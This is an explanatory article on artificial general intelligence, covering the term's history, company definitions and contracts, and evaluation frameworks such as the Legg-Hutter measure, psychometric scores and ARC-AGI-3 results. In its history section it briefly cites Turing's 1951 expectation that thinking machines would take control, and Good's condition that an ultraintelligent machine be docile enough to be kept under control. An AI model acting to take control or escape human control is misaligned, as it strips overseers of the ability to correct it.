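# Artificial general intelligence: what the term means, why many researchers expect it soon, and how that expectation affects them

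## What do people mean by AGI, and where does the term come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work a person can do. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and definitions vary in wording, but the core idea is fairly stable. *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, defines it as a human-level or better ability to learn, reason and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng describes a system that can learn any mental task a typical human can.

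The opposite of AGI is narrow AI, which works only within a single domain. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein better than any human scientist. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists both among systems that are already superhuman in one domain. Neither can transfer its skill to another domain. An ordinary person plays chess far worse than Deep Blue but can also learn to fill in a tax form and explain it to a neighbour. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* treats this kind of transfer as the defining property of a general system, which would learn new skills efficiently and apply old knowledge in new settings without engineers retraining it for each task.

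The everyday meaning of AGI has also narrowed over the years. An old informal test, which people often credit to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was whether a machine could walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Robots turned out to be bad at this sort of task. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes how common definitions then dropped the physical world, narrowing first to cognitive tasks and later to whatever a human could do at a computer with an internet connection. So someone who predicts AGI within three years often isn't predicting that machines will be able to do physical work such as plumbing.

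### The working vocabulary

Most of the systems that people now argue about are large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers have the network repeatedly guess the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve its guesses. Further training then rewards useful answers and correct solutions to problems. Nearly all of these models use the Transformer, a network design that the Google Brain team invented in 2017, according to Google DeepMind. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that run on such models.

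Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train a model. It comes up often in arguments about AGI because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and because anyone with the figures can count it, unlike intelligence. Companies that train the most capable models are called frontier labs, and the standard examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

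A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Benchmark scores are the most common evidence of progress, but they need careful reading because the test problems may have leaked into the training text and, as IEEE notes, a pass does not show how the model solved the problem. An agent is a model inside a loop of other software that lets it plan, use tools such as a web browser or a code editor, keep notes, look at the results and choose a next step. Agents can take on jobs with many steps, while chatbots answer questions, so agents matter more to anyone asking whether machines could replace a researcher or an office worker.

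Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, which is separate from how capable it is. A timeline is a person's estimate of when a stated AI milestone will arrive, and people with "short timelines" expect it within a few years. The milestone has to be stated because two people who mean different things by AGI can give dates a decade apart without disagreeing.

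### AGI and superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Many writers expect it to follow soon after AGI, and some use the two words interchangeably within a single paragraph. One common argument for a short gap, which the journalist Hal Hodson describes in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine *1843*, is that skull size and the body's small energy supply limit a human brain, whereas a program can run on as many processors as its owner can buy. Another is that machine abilities are uneven. Computers already beat people at arithmetic, chess and recall, so a machine that had caught up with people on its weakest intellectual skill would already be far ahead on many others.

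The most important reason is self-improvement. A machine that could do all intellectual work could do AI research, so the next machine might come sooner and be better. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, described how human-level AI could lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Whether this would happen that fast is a hard question about chips, experiments and diminishing returns, which a later section discusses.

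The claim that AGI, a system with broad abilities at roughly human level, is coming is separate from the claim that superintelligence will follow. The second claim needs more premises, chiefly that AI research will speed up a great deal once machines do it and that nothing else will become the bottleneck, so a person can accept the first and reject the second. Muehlhauser and Salamon themselves wrote only that people "may" see an intelligence explosion. The distinction also has a practical use. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations, Jerome Glenn treats narrow, general and super intelligence as three successive stages and argues that the conditions under which AGI begins will determine whether superintelligence benefits humanity. On his view, governments still have decisions to make at the AGI stage.

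### How the idea got its name

The goal of building machines with general intelligence is as old as the field of AI. On 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues requested support for a two-month, ten-man summer study at Dartmouth College. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, most people accept their document, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, as the origin of the phrase "artificial intelligence". The four researchers conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. Because these aims were so broad, "artificial intelligence" in 1955 meant roughly what "AGI" means today.

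In the proposal, McCarthy and colleagues also thought the major obstacle was programmers' inability to make full use of the machines they had, rather than a lack of machine capacity. Developers of large language models have taken nearly the opposite approach. They use a great deal of machine capacity to find the rules of English instead of writing them down for the model.

The idea that such machines might not stop at the human level is older still. In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on Turing's wartime code-breaking team, developed this into an argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent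 machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. Quotations often leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in a book excerpt on Bookmate). That condition describes the problem researchers now call alignment. Good nonetheless opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of the paper's roughly fifty pages present a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memory, because Good thought designers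 would need to understand human thought before they could build an ultraintelligent machine.

History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good with the whole idea. That is slightly generous, given Turing's earlier remark and the Dartmouth proposal's item on self-improvement. Good added the idea that each improvement would make the machine better at improving itself further. His argument starts with a machine already far above human level. He did not show that a machine merely equal to a person would set off the same process, so later writers had to add that step.

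The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came three decades later, from outside AI research. It appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races that Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, prepared for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. His main worry was self-replicating manufacturing. If two rival states could each double their arsenals in minutes or hours, neither could safely let the other start first. He saw AI as a second route to the same instability, since a state whose factories and forces ran without people could order them into action "without delay or resistance".

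He called the kind of AI that would do this "advanced artificial general intelligence". He defined it as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human mind at essentially any point in industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle. They need not resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could do the work in place of people. This criterion is close to the economic definitions that companies adopted twenty years later.

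Gubrud also argued that a machine that reasons as well as a person would have other advantages. It wouldn't get tired, and it could be connected directly to calculators and databases. Its makers could copy it as fast as they could build hardware, without twenty years of schooling for each copy. Its components would pass signals about a million times faster than neurons do. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote. He added that real systems would likely develop through unexpected forms and skip the stage of merely matching human intelligence.

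Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, and it was coined again independently around 2002. The account of how that happened comes mostly from one participant, Ben Goertzel. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". He knew that title would annoy people, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, implied that everyone else's work was weak, and philosophers already used it for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Springer published the book in 2005 by Goertzel's account and in 2007 by IBM's. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years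 after the email exchange, when somebody pointed him to it.

By the late 1990s, much of AI research focused on single tasks, with Deep Blue the most famous example, and some researchers felt that their colleagues had lost sight of the field's original goal. Mitchell told Scientific American that the term AGI was an attempt to get back to it. Joanna Bryson, who was working in the field at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. She points out that many of the "narrow" projects later advanced the whole field.

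Goertzel concedes that every part of the name is weak. He writes that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a completely clear idea of what intelligence is; Legg and a co-author once collected more than seventy definitions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, arguing that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people, because different abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn flexibly but plan badly. Her objection weakens the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine might have more or less of. It is less of a problem for the everyday meaning, which requires only that a machine can do most of a long list of tasks.

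### From fringe label to company goal

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a former games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, gave a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. As Hodson tells it, he started to say what he would discuss approaches to building, then hesitated before saying "AGI". The term was still a little embarrassing. Will Douglas Heaven's 2025 feature for *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised in HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025), uses the phrase "crackpot stuff" for its standing in the early 2000s. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference. That November he founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel. The company raised £2m, including £1.4m from Thiel.

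DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company for $600m in January 2014, about four years after Hassabis had stumbled over the term AGI in public. According to a source of Hodson's who knew the deal, the two sides had also signed an agreement that would put any core AGI technology DeepMind developed under the control of an ethics board.

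OpenAI started in December 2015 with the same goal. Its founding announcement, quoted in a hostile history of the term in AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, used the phrase "human-level AI". The company's later charter used the term AGI and defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition makes AGI a question about labour markets rather than minds. Soon afterwards, in a leaked agreement described in Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, Microsoft and OpenAI set the threshold at a system able to generate $100 billion in profit.

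Until late 2022, AGI mainly interested specialists and investors. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the public could try a single program that would draft a letter, debug code and explain a poem. In 2023, Microsoft researchers announced that GPT-4, the OpenAI model that followed, showed "sparks" of AGI. By May 2024, OpenAI was describing its next model as a step on the path to AGI, and some prominent computer scientists were arguing that AGI had already arrived. Gopnik said that year that the term is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". The term had certainly become a marketing slogan, but DeepMind's founders had the goal before they had anything to market, so it is hard to argue that the ambition was invented for marketing.

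### The rival names

As the term AGI spread, several of the people who had done the most to popularize it began to avoid it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, because two people would probably not agree on the month or even the year it happened.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he complained that AGI is imprecise and has picked up a lot of science-fiction baggage and hype. He instead described a model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner across most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. Most definitions of AGI require much less, so a person's predicted date for powerful AI should be no earlier than their date for AGI.

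"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects on the world rather than by its abilities. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is useful to funders and governments because they have to prepare for AI's effects. A set of systems with large gaps in their abilities could still be transformative, while a general system might not be if it were too expensive to run. However, nobody can test in advance whether a model will be transformative.

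"Superintelligence" names a goal beyond AGI. Altman wrote in *Reflections* (January 2025) that OpenAI was beginning to aim for it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who reportedly led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at team meetings, left in 2024 to co-found a company called Safe Superintelligence. Heaven, in a passage that Mind Matters reprints, calls superintelligence "the hot new flavor", which arrived just as talk of AGI became commonplace. His suspicion of the branding seems fair, because a lab that needs investors has a reason to name a new target, though a lab that believes it is close to AGI also has an honest reason to do so.

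James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the point more forcefully in an essay that Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* summarises. He notes that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, and argues that once the public accepts AGI as inevitable, it stops asking whether anyone should build it. That loss of scrutiny is a serious worry whatever the technology turns out to do. But commercial interest explains less about the prediction than it seems to, because Turing, Good and Gubrud all expected machines to pass the human level and none of them was selling AI.

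## What would count as AGI, and do today's systems meet any definition?

People who disagree about whether AGI exists are often applying different definitions to the same models. Some definitions are based on how well a system pursues goals of any kind. Others are based on its performance at paid work, its rank among human workers, its scores on psychological tests, or how fast it learns something new. Systems available in 2026 arguably meet the looser definitions but fall short of some stricter ones. For several others, the answer is unknown because the necessary test hasn't been run or can't be.

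### A formula for intelligence

The most exact definition comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) reduces the definitions psychologists had offered to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It then gives each part of the sentence a mathematical meaning.

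An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, a capable player notices after a while and changes the guess. Almost any game, puzzle or exam can be described as an environment, so we can specify a test by describing its environment.

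For each environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect. This total has to stay finite even if the interaction never ends. Researchers usually ensure that by shrinking later rewards at a fixed rate, but this limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts only about a third as much as an immediate one. Legg and Hutter avoid this limit by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

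The results from infinitely many environments must still be combined, and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. They illustrate the principle with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but a polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule.

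Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. Every additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, and the universal intelligence of an agent π is then

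Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ that meets the limit on total reward.

An environment that needs a 20-bit program thus counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs a 10-bit program.

No computer can calculate this sum exactly. Finding K for an environment requires knowing that no shorter program describes it. Some short programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will stop and produce an answer. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to approximate the sum, but conceded that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The formula is still used mainly as a theoretical reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, describes AI progress as a rise in an agent's "hypothetical" Legg-Hutter score.

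Even a perfect approximation would leave some difficulties. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The objection is serious because the weights largely determine the score. Very simple environments dominate the sum, so an agent could get much of its score from toy worlds unlike any office or laboratory. The formula also doesn't specify what score would count as "general" or "human", so it could in principle rank two systems but not settle whether either is AGI.

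### Economic definitions and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's charter, with its test of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", avoids these abstractions. People already pay each other for work, so there is a list of jobs and a price for each. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, adopt nearly the same definition because it concerns measurable performance. (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft and RAND's staff checked it.)

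The charter doesn't specify which humans a system should be compared with. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average over everybody. The set of tasks also changes. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that an evaluator would have to test a system against a list of jobs that never stops growing, so in practice nobody can assess whether a system meets the definition.

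Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed something closer to a usable test. In his "economic Turing test", an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and it passes if the employer decides to hire it. The employer's decision settles whether the agent performed well enough. Mann would consider AI transformative once agents could pass the test in half of all jobs, weighted by pay. However, running the test across a whole economy would be expensive and would involve deceiving many employers.

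Economic definitions also mix up what a system can do with what firms use it for. A model might be able to do a job years before regulation, cost and habit allow it to. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Nobody has measured 2026 systems against most paid work. The evidence covers individual occupations, mainly programming. Fletcher and Khan report that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the coding abilities of the company's model Claude are comparable to those of its best software engineers. Even if that is right, programming is only one occupation, and one where a computer can check much of the output automatically. The charter's definition also requires "highly autonomous" systems, which are harder to build than systems that do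 good work under close supervision.

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. Accountants could check the $100 billion profit threshold for AGI in Microsoft and OpenAI's leaked agreement, but it was a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Fletcher and Khan ask what it would mean for an AI system, rather than the company selling it, to generate the profit.

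The two companies revised the arrangement in October 2025. Under the terms in Microsoft (2025), Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that AGI had arrived. Outside experts were needed because an early declaration would have given OpenAI more freedom, so Microsoft had reason to dispute one. The software developer Simon Willison, in his history of the clause, quotes a further provision that let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. He also quotes a joint statement of 27 February 2026 in which the companies said that the contractual definition and the procedure had not changed.

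Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the deal. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft through 2030 (Microsoft, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* states that the AGI clause is gone. The panel therefore never ruled on a declaration, and the parties replaced the best-known attempt to give AGI a legal meaning with fixed dates.

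In court filings against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 and two of its variants were already a form of AGI. His claim warrants caution because he was a party to the case. Fletcher and Khan argue more generally that a contractual threshold for AGI changes incentives even when the technology stays the same, because it can reward a company for delay or for keeping the definition vague.

### Levels instead of a threshold

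In 2023 Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed treating AGI as a series of levels rather than a single threshold. Their "Levels of AGI" framework rates systems on performance (how well they do compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can handle). The scale, as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), runs from level 0, no AI, to level 5, a superhuman system that outperforms everyone. In between, an "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, and "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults.

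Each level has a narrow and a general version. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, are virtuoso narrow systems because each reached the 99th percentile at a single game. Morris and colleagues put the ChatGPT of 2023 at the lowest general level, "emerging AGI". Specifying the level can resolve some false disagreements, since a person who says AGI is here may mean emerging AGI while another who says it is far away may mean virtuoso AGI.

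The difficulty is in choosing the tasks. Suppose a model writes code better than 99% of professional programmers but manages a month-long project about as well as an untrained person. It would rate as virtuoso at the first task and barely emerging at the second, and its general level would depend on how many tasks of each kind the evaluator included. Fletcher and Khan also criticize the framework for leaving open which tasks should count and how to sample them fairly. Current models are uneven in this way, so the choice of tasks could change their rating by a level or more.

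*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later paper by researchers at Google, presents the levels as a first step. It says that a lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress and for policymakers to design rules. To address this, it proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match, which brings the framework closer to how psychologists test people.

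### Testing models as psychologists test people

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. The group has more than thirty members, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the language-model critic Gary Marcus. To make the definition measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. When the same people tended to do well on a group of tests, psychologists took this as a sign that the tests drew on the same underlying ability. Most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians now give to individuals follow this classification, at least loosely.

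The map covers some abilities that make little sense for software. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities in one standard version of the theory and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues set aside six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. Each of the remaining ten contributes up to 10 points, for a maximum of 100. The table shows the group's published scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

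| Ability (10 points each) | Examples of what evaluators test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a detail in a document, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, inferring an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list, following a long film | 2 | 4 |
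| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing many ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describing images, mentally rotating shapes | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, copying and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from sight and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked. Both models did best on abilities that benefit most from training on large amounts of text. GPT-5 got full marks in reading, writing and mathematics, but neither model scored any points for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call this uneven profile "jagged".

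Long-term storage means keeping something learned from recent experience. Typical questions require the model to name a person it met yesterday or apply a formatting rule a colleague explained earlier in the week. A standard language model cannot do this because the numbers it learned in training stay fixed afterward. It can use the text in its context window, which is the text it processes at one time, but it keeps nothing from that text once the text is gone.

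Developers compensate by putting whole collections of documents into very long context windows or by attaching a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts take a lot of computing power and fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience, and that searching a database can't replace learning from what happened. A search tool also hides the models' tendency to make things up. Both models scored zero out of four points for avoiding invented facts.

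Each of the ten abilities is worth 10% of the total, so a later model that earned full marks in nine but could not store a memory would score 90%. No further improvement in mathematics or vision could raise that score. The model would be like a colleague who arrives every morning with no recollection of any previous day at work, even though 90% sounds nearly human. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

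Combining the ability scores differently would change the overall results. If long-term storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5 would fall from 57% to about 51%. If evaluators multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, on the grounds that a mind is only as good as its weakest part, both models would score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that equal weights are only one of many reasonable choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several families of AGI definitions, counts it as a strength of the psychometric approach that AI developers cannot change the list of abilities, since psychologists fixed it. It also finds that evaluators must choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines and how to combine the scores, and that the definition does not specify whether good performance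 when prompted is enough.

A more basic problem with using a human profile as the threshold is that people can have general intelligence without scoring 100%. A well-educated deaf adult, for example, would lose most or all of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. It is therefore unclear why a machine should need a full score. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a full score as mastery across all the tested areas, which is a higher bar than having a degree.

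The published scores are also old. An August 2026 copy of the project's website still lists Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and later papers rely on those scores. The framework is a set of task descriptions rather than an automatic test, so anyone could grade a newer model by hand, though two graders might disagree. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* names visual processing and continual learning as the biggest remaining gaps and describes them as tractable. Newer models would probably score above 57%. It would be more informative to know whether any of them would earn substantial points for long-term storage, but there is no official answer.

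### Learning new skills

Every test so far measures what a system can already do. François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC benchmarks, thinks this is the wrong thing to measure. In 2019 he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience, allowing for what it knew beforehand and how unfamiliar the task is. If two programs played a game equally well, one after a thousand practice games and the other after ten million, a test of skill would give them the same score, but Chollet would call the one that practiced less more intelligent.

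As Fletcher and Khan summarise his view, he objects to ordinary benchmarks because developers can raise a system's score with large amounts of data or by tuning it narrowly to the task. The ARC tests are meant to prevent this by using problems that are new to the test-taker and need little prior knowledge. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small interactive environments without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what the goal is.

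Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles but 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). The ARC-AGI-3 score was still a large advance. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that the best frontier model had scored about 0.5%, while people could solve every environment.

On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because each test used a different harness, the software that passes observations to a model and manages its notes. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models.

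Which number is right depends on what is being called intelligent. A customer buys a model together with its surrounding software, just as an employer hires a person who can keep a notebook, so 99.9% fairly describes what the complete product did. But part of that result reflects the skill of the engineers who decided how to manage the model's notes. This matters a lot for Chollet's definition, which is supposed to separate a system's own learning from its makers' preparation.

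The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, although OpenAI says the model "saturates" the test. The foundation's caution is justified because Astra still falls well short of people, who solve all the environments, on the like-for-like harness. The benchmark also covers only part of what people mean by general intelligence. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, the abstract reasoning that ARC tests measure falls under just one of ten abilities. A system could solve every ARC environment and still invent facts or forget what it did yesterday. Such a test can therefore provide good evidence that a system lacks something people have, but much weaker evidence that nothing is missing.

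### Checklists for forecasters

Metaculus, where the public predicts the dates of future events, has two well-known questions about AGI. Each lists tasks that a single system must be able to perform, because a forecasting site needs a definition that a moderator can apply without philosophical argument.

To count as "weakly general" AI, a system has to pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It also has to resolve sentences with ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen image with a limited amount of play. The question about the "first general AI system" requires a system that can pass a long Turing test with text, images and sound, use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, answer expert-level questions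 across many subjects, and write working programs.

Such lists prevent anyone from quietly changing the standard when a machine gets close. But they become outdated, because the people who wrote them picked tasks that looked hard for machines at the time, and language models have turned out to be far better at exams than at handling model cars. A question can also stay open because no one has tried the tasks, since a lab that sells software for programmers has little reason to spend weeks on an old video game or a formal Turing test. Both questions were still open in July 2026. That is weak evidence against the claim that AGI exists in the sense most companies use, because their definitions don't include physical assembly.

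### Has AGI already arrived?

Several people have said in 2026 that AGI has arrived. Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models qualify, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar claim in 2023. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* bases its conclusion on Astra's ARC result and on a definition Forrester had published thirteen months earlier.

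The position is more reasonable than it may sound. If "general" means broad rather than complete, a system that can discuss contract law, correct a proof and write a working program is plainly general in a way that the chess computer Deep Blue was not. No one can do everything that other people can do, yet people count as generally intelligent. They also make mistakes, forget things and believe falsehoods, so it would be odd to demand perfection from a machine. A program with the abilities of a 2026 model would probably have astonished most AI researchers twenty years ago.

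Supporters of the claim also complain that the standard keeps rising. The title of Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* states the complaint, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe AGI as a constantly moving goalpost. Forrester says it declined to extend its definition as the rest of the industry has done. Some of these changes look like motivated reasoning, but it is also sensible to revise a test that turns out to measure less than people had assumed. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov showed that playing chess well does not require the rest of human intelligence, so it would have been a mistake to keep chess as the standard just to be consistent.

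Most replies point out that the models' abilities are uneven. Goldfeder and colleagues read Chen and his co-authors as claiming that language alone is enough for intelligence. They respond with Wozniak's coffee test, arguing that a person can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and that fluency in language does not give a machine that ability. Marcus disputed in September 2026 that Astra is AGI, according to *AGI has arrived*, an article in the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*. He had earlier put his name to the framework on which GPT-5 scored 57%.

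Fletcher and Khan see the unevenness as a difference between closed and open worlds. A benchmark question has a stated problem and a correct answer, while much human work begins with conflicting goals, missing information and unwritten rules. They accept that current models perform plausibly in an unusually wide range of contexts, but regard success at coding or translation as evidence of specialised competence under well-defined conditions.

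Reliability is a related concern, especially in long jobs. If a model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, it will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. People also make errors, but they tend to notice more of them than models do, and they learn from them, which again depends on memory.

Forrester concedes much of this. It says that what Astra learned during the ARC test disappeared when the run ended and that the result needed a special harness from OpenAI, so the model met the firm's threshold for self-learning "just barely". Astra was weaker still on collaboration, another of the firm's criteria, because current models do not adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up the shared background that a colleague would have. A critic could accept all of this and still conclude that AGI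 is not here, because the two sides disagree mostly about where to put the threshold rather than about what Astra can do.

On the available evidence, 2026 systems meet definitions that require only breadth, such as the lowest general level in Morris and colleagues' scheme. In the last published scores, AI systems fell well below a well-educated adult's overall abilities, mainly because of weak memory and perception, but those scores predate the current models. There is not enough evidence to claim that current systems outperform people at most paid work. Because these definitions differ so much, a claim that AGI has or hasn't arrived is unclear unless it specifies which one it uses.

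### Should researchers drop the term?

Some researchers think the concept of AGI is itself flawed and that no better definition will fix it. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that the field should stop treating AGI as the goal of its research. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a more mathematical criticism. It argues that the claim "this system is AGI" is undefined, rather than false, unless the speaker specifies a set of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, how to score performance, and how much computing power, memory and time the system may use.

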